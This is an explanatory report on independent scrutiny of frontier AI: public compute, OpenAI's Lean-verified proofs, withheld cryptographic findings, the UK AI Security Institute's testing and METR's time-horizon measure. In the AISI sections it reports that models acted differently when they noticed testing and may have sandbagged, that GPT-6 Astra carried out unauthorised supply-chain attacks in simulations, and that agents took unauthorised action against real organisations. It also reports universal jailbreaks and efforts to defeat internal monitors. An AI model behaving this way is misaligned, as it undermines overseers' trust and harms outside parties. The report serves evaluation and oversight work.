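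California's planned public computing cluster, CalCompute, does not yet provide any computing. SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, called for a consortium to design it, but according to the text on Counsel Stack, that section takes effect only once the state funds it. The state left the project out of its budget in May 2026. An independent group then formed its own consortium, with the approval of the state's Government Operations Agency, and plans to publish its report by January 1, 2027. StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026) adds that the agency endorsed CalCompute in November. The agency wants independent researchers to have enough computing power to test advanced AI systems, and would pay for it with a surcharge on the fees that developers pay to outside verification organisations.

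Much of the hardware for independent research comes from companies. Nvidia contributed $77 million of the $152 million for Ai2's current infrastructure project, Google provided Marin's chips, and NAIRR relies on its private partners. Donors can stop donating, although they can't take back results that are already published. The Swiss depend less on donors because Alps is a public machine.

### Researchers leaving for industry

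GeekWire's *Microsoft adds more former Ai2 researchers to its Superintelligence team* names at least ten former Ai2 employees who had joined that team by May 2026, including the former chief executive, Ali Farhadi, and the core of the Olmo group. Money was probably only part of the reason they left. Bill Hilf, who chairs Ai2's board, said it was very hard to do extreme-scale work on models inside a non-profit, and that the board had to ask whether trying to keep up was the best use of charitable money.

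Ai2's main funder is a $3.1 billion foundation created on the instructions of the institute's late founder, Paul Allen. The foundation used to give Ai2 an annual budget but is moving to funding individual proposals. People familiar with the change told GeekWire that they expected it to favour practical applications over building open models (*Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers*). The foundation's spokesperson said that Ai2's mission was unchanged and that the foundation was still working out its strategy.

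Ai2 is still working on open models. Iz Beltagy, a member of the original Olmo team, has returned, and in October 2026 Ai2 released new open software for training larger models. But a project like Olmo depends on a few people who know how to train a model from scratch, and a company can hire most of them at once. Lambert left too, though he intends to keep working on open models. He blames a system that gives scientists too little support for work in the public interest, rather than the colleagues who go to industry.

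### Account bans and the safe harbour

Studying open models does not replace testing the products people use, which requires an account. Companies' terms of service usually forbid what a safety tester has to do, such as tricking the model into giving dangerous instructions. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) warns that testers risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. Companies have suspended the accounts of researchers who reported flaws. The threat alone can deter research, since a doctoral student whose thesis depends on access to a model has good reason to choose a safer subject.

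"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes that developers adopt a safe harbour, a commitment to protect people who test their systems in good faith. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for one. The idea comes from computer security, where many companies promise not to take legal action against people who look for flaws in their software and report them responsibly. The US Department of Justice also offers these security researchers some legal protection.

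The main difficulty is recognising good faith. A tester who asks a chatbot for working malware looks like a criminal who does the same, and a criminal who gets caught can claim to be a researcher. Registering testers in advance would help, but a company that controls the register could leave out its critics. A university or another independent body could run the register instead.

The Stanford authors reviewed the policies of seven leading developers and found that none fully protected independent research. Some came closest by paying outsiders who reported security flaws. Such payments reward someone who finds a way to read other customers' conversations, but they may do nothing for someone who shows that a chatbot gives dangerous advice.

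## OpenAI's proofs and the withheld cryptographic findings

University researchers can test the models that companies release, but in the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced discoveries by models that the public could not use. Some were mathematical proofs, which anyone could eventually download and check. Others were weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported these to the US government and kept the details secret.

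### OpenAI's October announcement

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced results by an internal model in mathematics, computer science and physics. The Chinese technology site DoNews covered them in *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026). The physics result was a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined.

Physicists use this theory to describe the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together. Its predictions agree with experiments, but nobody had proved that a consistent theory of this kind exists in the four dimensions of space and time. Such a proof is half of a problem for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million, and OpenAI claimed only this half. The other half is to prove that the theory has a "mass gap", which means that its particles can't be arbitrarily light.

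OpenAI gave the results in each field to a group of outside experts it called shepherds. They were to verify the proofs, explain them to human readers, trace the earlier work behind them and decide how to release the material. David Gross, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on the strong force, chaired the five-member committee for Yang–Mills. Another member, Arthur Jaffe, had written the official description of the prize problem with the physicist Edward Witten.

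### What a Lean proof lets anyone check

OpenAI's proof was in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean proof contains the definitions, the theorem and every step of the argument as code. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. Anyone who has the files can run this check on their own computer, without trusting OpenAI or understanding the argument. They do have to trust the kernel, which many people have examined, and check that the proof assumes only the standard axioms. Lean can list the axioms a proof uses.

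Computer checking matters because AI proofs can be far too long to read. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), he released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean with a short explanatory note. Reading it at a hundred lines a minute would take about 2,800 hours.

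Lean also catches mistakes that human reviewers miss. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE*, Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026) had AI agents translate an important quantum computing proof into Lean. The translation took 63 days and 126,367 lines of code, and it led them to correct several conditions and error bounds in the published version.

But Lean can't check whether the theorem in the code is the one a company announced. Suppose a company claims to have proved that there are infinitely many twin primes, which are pairs such as 11 and 13 that differ by two. If the programmer writes "differ by at most two" and forgets to require two different primes, every prime forms a pair with itself. Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes, so the theorem in the code is true and easy to prove. Lean would rightly accept the proof, although it doesn't show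 that there are infinitely many twin primes. Lu and colleagues designed their system partly to prevent this kind of "statement drift".

Mathematicians agree on how to state the Riemann hypothesis in a few lines, but it is much harder to state what it means for a quantum field theory to exist.

### What the committee added

The committee therefore concentrated on the theorem itself. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote on November 3 in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were comparing the theorem's definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and checking that the Lean proof agreed with the informal account of it.

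Mathematicians have lists of axioms that a quantum field theory should satisfy, but very different theories can satisfy the same list. *Formalization of QFT* (Douglas, Hoback and colleagues, 2026), published in March, gives a Lean proof that the "free" theory in four dimensions, in which particles pass through each other without interacting, satisfies one such list. A proof only that some four-dimensional theory satisfies those axioms would therefore repeat a known result, and it would not be about the strong force. Jaffe and Witten's *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory* also requires the theory to behave at very short distances as physicists' existing calculations predict.

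In the committee's statement of November 25, Douglas and colleagues reported that OpenAI's formal theorem had initially been "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them, so the model's construction was right even though OpenAI's proposed test of it was inadequate. Running Lean alone would have verified a theorem slightly weaker than the one announced, and few people have the training to notice the difference.

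OpenAI had already had a similar problem in September, when there was no committee to catch it. It announced on a press call that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, another of Clay's prize problems, which asks whether the equations for moving fluids can break down. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, the published proof was narrower than the announcement suggested, and OpenAI said it would not claim the prize. The proof covers fluids pushed by an outside force, which mathematicians expected to be a much easier case than fluids with no outside force. Critics also disputed who deserved credit and whether the Lean theorem matched the informal one.

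Credit was a problem with the Yang–Mills proof too, as the committee found that OpenAI had not properly acknowledged the earlier work on which the construction rests. Lean cannot detect this because it only checks whether a proof is valid. The committee could compare the finished proof with published papers, but OpenAI is in a better position to find out what the model drew on while it worked.

Human authors can be much more specific. *Construction of the 2D non-Abelian Yang-Mills-Higgs measure via stochastic quantisation* (2026) deals with a related theory in two dimensions. Its authors say they started in April 2025, had the main ideas by February 2026 and presented them at three places that spring. They also list the seven lemmas and propositions for which they used GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. These details let readers see which parts to credit to people.

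### The dispute over holding the proof back

Eight days after OpenAI's announcement, the committee still had not released the Lean proof. The public had heard about a historic result but had nothing to check, and many people objected.

Douglas and colleagues defended the delay in their November 25 statement. They argued that a group like theirs should hold such material for a short, fixed period so that it can publish the proof with an account of what it does and does not establish. They compared this to the few days that the preprint server arXiv takes to screen submissions. But they conceded that a group should not set its own policy on delays, and they want physicists to settle the question in open discussion.

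Until that happens, the committee will not withhold anything. On November 25 it released the rest of OpenAI's material as received, marking each item as unassessed and listing the problems it knew of. According to KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*, the group's work also covers quantum chromodynamics, which includes quarks, and possible completions of the Standard Model of particle physics.

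The new policy seems better than the old one, at least for Lean proofs. The committee found that the theorem was too weak, which is a good reason to have a committee but a weaker reason to keep the file private in the meantime. Other experts could have looked for the same flaw, and a clear label would have warned everyone else.

### What outsiders still don't know about the model

Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the discovery of the Yang–Mills proof, although anyone can now check the proof itself. DoNews describes the model only as internal. The committee's statements of November 3 and 25 give no figures for what the proof cost, how many attempts failed or how much people helped.

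OpenAI disclosed a little more about its Navier–Stokes proof. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* reported that the company had used 10,000 agents. If all of them ran for the full 88 hours, the total was 880,000 agent-hours. Estimating the cost would require knowing how much computing power each agent used.

The best public evidence on failures comes from a separate batch of AI-generated results that OpenAI released in October. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* counts 722 manuscripts in 372 families of results, from about 4,000 problems that the model attempted. The model's success rate was about 18% if each manuscript solved one problem, or about 9% if each family counts as one success. About half of the manuscripts were unverified when OpenAI released them, so the true rate could be lower. Even so, publishing the number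 of attempts lets readers see that the released results are a selection.

Mathematicians can accept a theorem without this information, but governments need it to judge how capable the model is and what it might do next. The Lean file could be identical either way, but a proof that cost $10,000 and worked the first time would be much stronger evidence of rapid progress than one that cost $100 million after a thousand failures.

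### The withheld cryptographic findings

Skill at mathematics can also be dangerous, because banks, phones and websites protect their data with methods that are secure only while certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve. In a joint statement on December 2, the NSA (the main American codebreaking agency) and two other US agencies pointed to AI models' recent success on unsolved mathematical problems. They announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use.

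The announcement confused many people because Anthropic had published a different finding two days earlier, a theoretical weakness in two of the "post-quantum" standards, the newer methods designed to withstand future quantum computers. Outside cryptographers could read that research and soon judged that it posed no practical threat. Nobody had published the discoveries behind the agencies' warning.

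Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed on December 3 that the new encryption threat was unrelated to Anthropic's research. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, quotes the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, as saying "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". Whitehouse would not name the algorithms and referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA.

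On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

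| Who | What they had to go on | What they told the public |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own findings and methods | The weaknesses are mathematical and not an immediate threat to the public |
| NSA and two other US agencies | The companies' private reports | The discoveries affect some cryptography in use, but pose no "immediate and widespread threat" |
| NCSC | Classified information from its US partner | The discovery is new and valid, and concerns algorithms in use |
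| Most academic cryptographers | Public statements and rumours | Guesses, or nothing |

The public had good reason to believe the weaknesses were real. Two competing companies and two governments agreed that they were, and a false alarm would have embarrassed all of them. These confirmations were not fully independent, because the companies told the Americans, who then told the NCSC. The NCSC is part of Britain's codebreaking agency and has the expertise to check such a claim, but Martin's report does not make clear whether its staff repeated the work.

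People had much weaker grounds for believing there was no immediate threat. The US agencies made that assessment in consultation with the companies, and everyone who repeated it wanted to prevent a panic. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) points out that neither the companies nor the government had made clear whether the discoveries broke any algorithm or only weakened the assumptions behind it. The assessment may well be correct, but outsiders could not verify it.

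Few independent experts could help. Christopher Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, wrote that academic cryptographers had been largely silent. He adds in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that, as he understands it, those who know the details are sworn to secrecy and risk being cut off from further information if they talk. The chief executive of Cloudflare, which handles much of the world's web traffic, said the company had been briefed. NIST, which sets America's civilian cryptography standards, issued one short statement that named no algorithms.

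Rumours spread while the cryptographic findings were withheld. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that cryptocurrencies plunged and cybersecurity shares soared as investors tried to work out what the warnings meant. A US official told them, "Bank accounts are not being drained. People don't need to hoard food."

### Whether the companies were right to withhold the details

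Software makers can often fix a flaw within weeks, after which its finder can publish the details. But replacing a cryptographic method takes years because it is built into so many devices and programs. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the US government had only recently brought forward its own deadline for the switch, from 2035 to 2030. Publishing the companies' methods in December would have helped attackers long before most organisations could protect themselves. Naming the algorithms would be less dangerous, but it would show other countries' AI developers where to look.

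The companies' own reasoning suggests that secrecy won't work for long. They argue that there are laboratories outside the United States, and that slowing down legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. If that is right, withholding the details only delays adversaries, and it is worth doing only if people use the delay to upgrade. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to the post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027.

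Organisations can follow this advice without knowing which algorithms are weak, because they can replace all the older ones. Secrecy therefore does less harm to those with the money and staff to do so. But a hospital that can afford to upgrade only a few systems this year would benefit a lot from knowing which to upgrade first. Soghoian also worries that a rushed switch will cause outages.

Soghoian also wants people outside the intelligence agencies to take part in deciding whether to disclose security flaws. The US government has a procedure for making these decisions about flaws it finds, but he thinks it favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it protects American communications but can use weaknesses in cryptography to read other people's.

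Gross's committee suggests one way to involve them. A small group of academic cryptographers could study the findings in confidence and publish a signed judgement of how serious they are, without naming the algorithms. The public would still have to trust the group, but its members would have no stake in selling AI models or reading foreign messages. The companies could also publish a digital fingerprint of their unpublished papers, a short code computed from a file that reveals nothing useful about its contents. When the papers come out, anyone could recompute the code to check that the companies had not changed them since.

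## The UK AI Security Institute: testing inside government and publishing the results

British officials knew about the withheld cryptographic findings because their American partners had told them, but the British government can investigate most frontier models itself. In November 2023, during an international summit on AI safety, it set up what is now the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* said ministers wanted to make sure developers were "not marking their own homework". AISI has since tested more than 30 leading models, some before release.

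### Access by agreement

No British law requires a developer to let AISI test a model. Companies voluntarily agreed at the 2023 summit to allow tests before release, but the agreement soon proved unreliable. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, a parliamentary committee found in 2024 that AISI had been unable to get some developers' models. The committee asked the next government to identify any company that had refused.

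The government has since made agreements with individual companies. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) lists memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere that include commitments to work with AISI, and a research partnership with Google DeepMind that covers shared data and joint publications. Microsoft made an agreement in May 2026. A memorandum of understanding normally has no legal force, so a company could stop cooperating without breaking any law.

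Companies get expert testing in return. AISI attacks a model's safeguards and tells the developer what it finds. In 2025, its work with OpenAI and Anthropic uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities. AISI also works closely with government specialists in weapons and computer security, whom a company can't easily hire.

According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, developers let its testers use a model through an API, sometimes before release and sometimes with different safeguards from those on the public version. AISI often can't train the model further to bring out hidden skills. It also doesn't always build special tools for each model or provide as much computing power as the model could use. AISI therefore warns that it may underestimate what models can do. Testing time can also be short, as it was with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

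Some arrangements now let AISI staff run tests that no outsider could run through an ordinary account. In July 2026, AISI described how its staff had tried to defeat the internal monitors of frontier AI companies.

### What AISI tests

AISI concentrates on AI capabilities that could threaten national security or public safety. It tests whether models can help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, whether they could escape human control, and how easily someone can get past their safeguards. It also studies effects on society, such as political persuasion and emotional dependence.

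The simplest tests are sets of questions. AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended questions each for biology and chemistry and gave them to people with PhDs or similar experience to compare models with experts. Knowing the answers doesn't mean someone could do the work, so AISI also sets longer tasks, such as writing full instructions for a laboratory procedure. Another language model grades the instructions, and AISI checked in a real laboratory that some of them were workable.

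To test how well models can carry out cyberattacks, AISI builds practice networks and hides short pieces of text, called flags, at successive stages of an attack. Testers use the flags a model finds to measure how far it got. They normally repeat each task ten times per model, because a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

The most expensive studies involve human participants. In one, AISI asked people without a scientific background to write instructions for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of producing workable instructions as a group with only the internet. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, this ratio would mean that about 54% of the AI group did, a success rate 2.7 times as high.

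### Who sees the results first

AISI published its Trends Report on December 18, 2025. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* states that until then "we've primarily shared our results within government channels and with AI companies". The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) also names national security partners and foreign counterparts as recipients.

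When AISI finds a way round a developer's safeguards, it has good reason to tell the developer first, so that the developer has time to fix the problem. Officials may also need time to prepare for an attack that a new model makes easier. These reasons don't apply to everything AISI learns. For example, an attacker would not have benefited from earlier publication of its survey of 2,028 people in Britain, which found that 33% had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the previous year and 4% did so daily.

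### The Frontier AI Trends Report

The Trends Report combined two years of tests, covering models released up to October 2025. Most of the results showed rapid improvement:

| What AISI measured | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Success on cyber tasks suited to someone early in a security career | Under 9% in late 2023 | About 50% in 2025 |
| Success on software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% in late 2023 | Over 40% by mid-2025 |
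| Length of cyber task that models complete half the time | Under 10 minutes in early 2023 | Over an hour by mid-2025 |
| Success on 11 simplified tasks related to self-copying, such as obtaining computing power | Under 5% in early 2023 | Over 60% by summer 2025 |
| Expert time needed to break a model's safeguards against biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, for a model released six months later |

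In 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete at least one of its expert-level cyber tasks, which usually require more than ten years' experience.

AISI reports its biology results relative to human experts, which makes them sound more dramatic than they are. It says the best models are almost 90% better than experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The experts scored 44%, so the best models scored about 83%. That is still a large difference, but the test used written questions, not bench work. AISI also mentions internal studies in which novices with access to a model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, but it gives no success rates. It adds that novices who used the model more were more likely to succeed, but this could simply be because keener participants used the model more and were also more likely to succeed.

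AISI's testers found a "universal jailbreak" for every system they examined. A universal jailbreak is a method that gets a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. How strong the safeguards were seemed to depend mostly on how much effort the company had put into them.

Part of the Trends Report is already out of date. In it, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. AISI published a faster estimate in May 2026. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament that the length had doubled every five months since late 2024, more than a fivefold increase each year, and that most recent models were well ahead of even that rate. AISI promised regular editions of the report, but its blog had not announced a second one by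 late October 2026.

### What the averages hide

AISI did not name the models or companies in its charts. It said it wanted to show trends rather than compare developers. Anonymity probably also made it easier to use results from tests that companies had allowed voluntarily.

One recent system withstood experts for hours, while others gave way to simple methods that anyone could find online, but the report doesn't name them. A hospital or school therefore can't use the results to choose a chatbot. Journalists can't ask the companies with weaker systems why they spent so little on safeguards, and nobody can compare AISI's results with a developer's own system card.

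An average success rate also doesn't show how a model's successes were spread across tasks. A 50% rate could mean that the model always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, in which case trying again would not help with the harder half. It could also mean that the model solves every task on half of its attempts, so an attacker who tried any task five times would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. AISI has the results for each task, but readers of the Trends Report have only the average. AISI also withholds the details of its most dangerous tasks to prevent misuse, so outsiders can't repeat those tests.

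The UK government's press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* then simplified the findings further, describing the rise from minutes to hours as a 40-fold improvement "between model generations". AISI had compared two unnamed models on one kind of request, in an area that companies defend especially well. Readers can't tell whether one developer had improved or the second model came from a more careful developer.

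The press release also claimed that no models in AISI's tests had shown "harmful or spontaneous behaviour". AISI itself made the narrower claim that its automated monitor had searched more than 2,700 records of past tests and found no signs that models were deliberately doing badly. But in a few cases models had noticed that they were being tested and acted differently, and AISI accepted that its monitor could have missed some deliberate failures.

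### Reports on named models

AISI had named models before. In late 2024 it published joint reports with its American counterpart on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which they had tested before release. AISI named models more often in 2026, including in reports on the cyber skills of GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview.

The July assessment of Kimi K3 shows how much more a reader can learn this way. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released the model on July 16 and planned to make its weights available by July 27. AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published their findings on July 23, so people deciding how to prepare for the open release had a few days' notice of what the model could do.

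UK AISI and CAISI asked Kimi K3 to write working attacks for 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. It scored 32% for its progress, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model for cyberattacks a month earlier. But it never reached the most serious stage, in which an attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. The most capable models reached that stage for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

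Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

The testers also cautioned that the network had no defenders and that setting off an alarm carried no penalty. They ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, so their overall estimate of its cyber skill was less certain than for other models. Carnegie Mellon University publishes the test based on Chrome, so other researchers can repeat that part of the work.

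AISI has been willing to publish findings that a partner might not welcome. In September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. (In a supply-chain attack, an intruder tampers with software that other people rely on.) AISI also disclosed a failure of its own in its *Incident Report*, after AI agents in one of its 2026 cyber tests took unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

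### Free software and research grants

AISI also helps others do this kind of work. In April 2024 it released Inspect, free software for testing language models. A tester supplies the tasks, the tools the model may use and a rule for scoring its answers. Inspect then runs the tasks and records what the model did. Laboratories that use the same tasks and settings in Inspect can compare their results, which is difficult when each has written its own software.

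Beaumont reports that governments, companies and academics around the world use Inspect and related tools. AISI has added software for running dangerous tests in a sealed-off environment and for searching long records of what agents do. In June 2026 it also published parts of its internal engineering methods. A university still has to get access to a model on its own, but it can use these tools instead of building everything else from scratch.

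AISI's largest grant scheme, the Alignment Project, received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and chose 60 projects, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. One group of economists is studying how to design rules and incentives for AI systems. A team at Stanford is working on a training method whose results are easier to predict.

The scheme has £27 million from governments, charities and companies. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also contributed. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, so a researcher who criticises OpenAI does not have to ask OpenAI for the money. The companies could still decline to contribute again. In February 2026 AISI planned to open another round that summer. AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar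 programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

### How independent AISI is

AISI needs the companies it examines to keep sending it models, although it doesn't sell them its tests. If a published finding cost a developer a large contract, the developer could give AISI less time with the next model, or none. The report on GPT-6 Astra suggests that this threat doesn't silence AISI, although outsiders can't know which findings it has softened or left out.

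The institute is also part of the government and follows ministers' priorities. In February 2025 ministers changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected a focus on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Government Technology's *New vision set out for AI Security Institute* quotes his assurance that the institute's work "won't change", but reports that it would get a new team to work with the Home Office on criminal misuse.

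In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, saw AISI's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science organisation as a turn towards defence. It warned that using frontier models for national security is itself risky because the models have security weaknesses.

AISI's later publications partly support Kyle. The institute kept studying persuasion and emotional dependence, which have little to do with weapons or crime. But in 2023 the government had also mentioned checking training data for bias, and the Trends Report does not include bias among the areas of testing.

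Being inside government gives AISI influence that a university would struggle to match. Its vice-chair, Jade Leung, also advises the government's AI Taskforce on security, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). On November 29, 2026, AISI's directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about AI that could improve itself without human involvement, and he quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports AISI's view that current safety techniques have serious limitations and that there is "no reliable evidence" they will be adequate for much more capable systems.

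The public could read the letter that afternoon because Burnham had asked AISI to publish it. Its warning supported his plans for an international agreement, and a letter that embarrassed the government might have stayed private.

### The wait for a British AI bill

A law could give AISI a right to test models and define its independence from ministers, but governments have so far avoided passing one. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, a minister replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point where people use them (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). That approach suits a regulator checking a medical device that contains AI, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to examine a general-purpose model before release.

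Pressure for a law grew in 2026. In October, Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover. On November 18, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the gaps in British regulation, including no statutory powers to access models, no independent checks on safety claims and no power to stop a dangerous development.

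Burnham has accepted part of this argument. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he wants countries to agree that independent experts can check how developers manage risks. For now, he is offering companies AISI's help with such checks, which they can decline. The government also announced £500 million for purposes including testing frontier AI and protecting schools and hospitals from cyberattacks.

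Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported on December 2 that the government would seek international agreement on safeguards before introducing a dedicated AI law. Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, and the leaders' summit is that November. If ministers wait until the summit to legislate, AISI could spend at least another year relying on companies' goodwill.

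### CAISI and the international network

The American government also relies on voluntary access. CAISI is part of NIST, the federal standards agency, and was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. It tests models before release by agreement with their developers, and a June 2026 executive order kept this voluntary.

That month OpenAI proposed a stronger plan, with compulsory tests by CAISI. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) found two weaknesses in it: CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. A short-staffed CAISI would therefore hardly delay anyone. CAISI would also develop some of its methods with the companies it was testing. Eight days later, Anthropic published a plan under which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

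AISI has more staff. In December 2025 the British government described its testing team as the largest of any government-backed AI body. AISI also publishes on a wider range of subjects, including its own methods and the behaviour of American models.

CAISI has published several evaluations of named Chinese models. It found that Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, was the most capable Chinese model at the time but behind the leading American ones. An American agency has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the model's weights are public, so researchers in other countries can run their own tests.

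AISI and CAISI both belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain chairs the network, and other members include the European Union and France, according to UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The network took its present name in 2025, dropping the word "safety" as AISI and CAISI had already done.

Its members try to agree on how to test models, so that a result from one country means the same in another. In a joint exercise in 2025, Singapore's institute led tests of whether agents would leak private information or help with fraud, and AISI led the cybersecurity tests. The tests on leaks and fraud covered nine languages, since an agent that behaves well in English may not in another language. The participants cared more about finding problems in their methods than about how the models scored.

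## METR's time horizon: how a non-profit's measurement became a public reference

Probably the best-known figure for the pace of AI progress comes from a non-profit, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). METR estimates the length of the tasks that an AI model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, and calls this the model's time horizon. AISI publishes the same kind of figure for cyber tasks.

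METR introduced the measure in March 2025, and its chart of time horizons spread quickly. Transformer's article *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called the measure "many people's first introduction" to the case that AI will matter a great deal. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), a news story on a British radio station's website, opens by describing the excitement over each update. According to foxphilip's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, the chart is a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, and the UN's scientific panel has also cited a time-horizon figure.

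The time horizon is appealing partly because it is measured in human working time. Few legislators know what a score of 70% on a coding benchmark means, but most people have some idea of what a person can get done in a day.

### From tasks to a number

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the easiest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person about three seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, with only examples to show the rules, takes 56 minutes. Making a tool for testing trades run 30 times faster takes eight hours. A computer can score every task.

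METR then had skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, do most of the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI models. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. If one person took one hour and another took four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), so a very slow attempt counts for less than it would in an ordinary average. For 21 tasks, the researchers estimated the time themselves.

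METR then connects each model to software that lets it run commands and see the results. Each model now gets six tries at every task. Reviewers look for attempts where the model tricked the automatic scoring without doing the work. Each attempt then counts as a success or a failure.

Models usually do better on short tasks than on long ones. METR describes the decline with a logistic curve, which looks like a stretched S:

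p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the time horizon, and β measures how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A computer finds the values of h and β that best fit the model's successes and failures. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero, so p is 50%.

Take a model with a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.6, which is about the average in METR's original data according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). With logarithms to base 2, each doubling of the task's length lowers log h − log t by one:

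| Time the task takes a person | log₂ h − log₂ t | Multiplied by β | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 2 | 1.2 | 77% |
| 2 hours | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 8 hours | −2 | −1.2 | 23% |

This model would have an 80% chance of success only on tasks of about 24 minutes, a fifth of its horizon. In practice, Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

METR explains on its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the horizon measures how hard a task is, and that models usually finish several times faster than people do. People often misread a two-hour horizon as meaning that a model can work by itself for two hours. A model also doesn't have an even chance on every task as long as its horizon. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three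 hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR publishes its raw data and analysis code, so readers can look up such details, which they can't do with AISI's Trends Report.

### The November 2026 results

In the original study, horizons rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, doubling about every seven months. METR (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks in January 2026 and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31.

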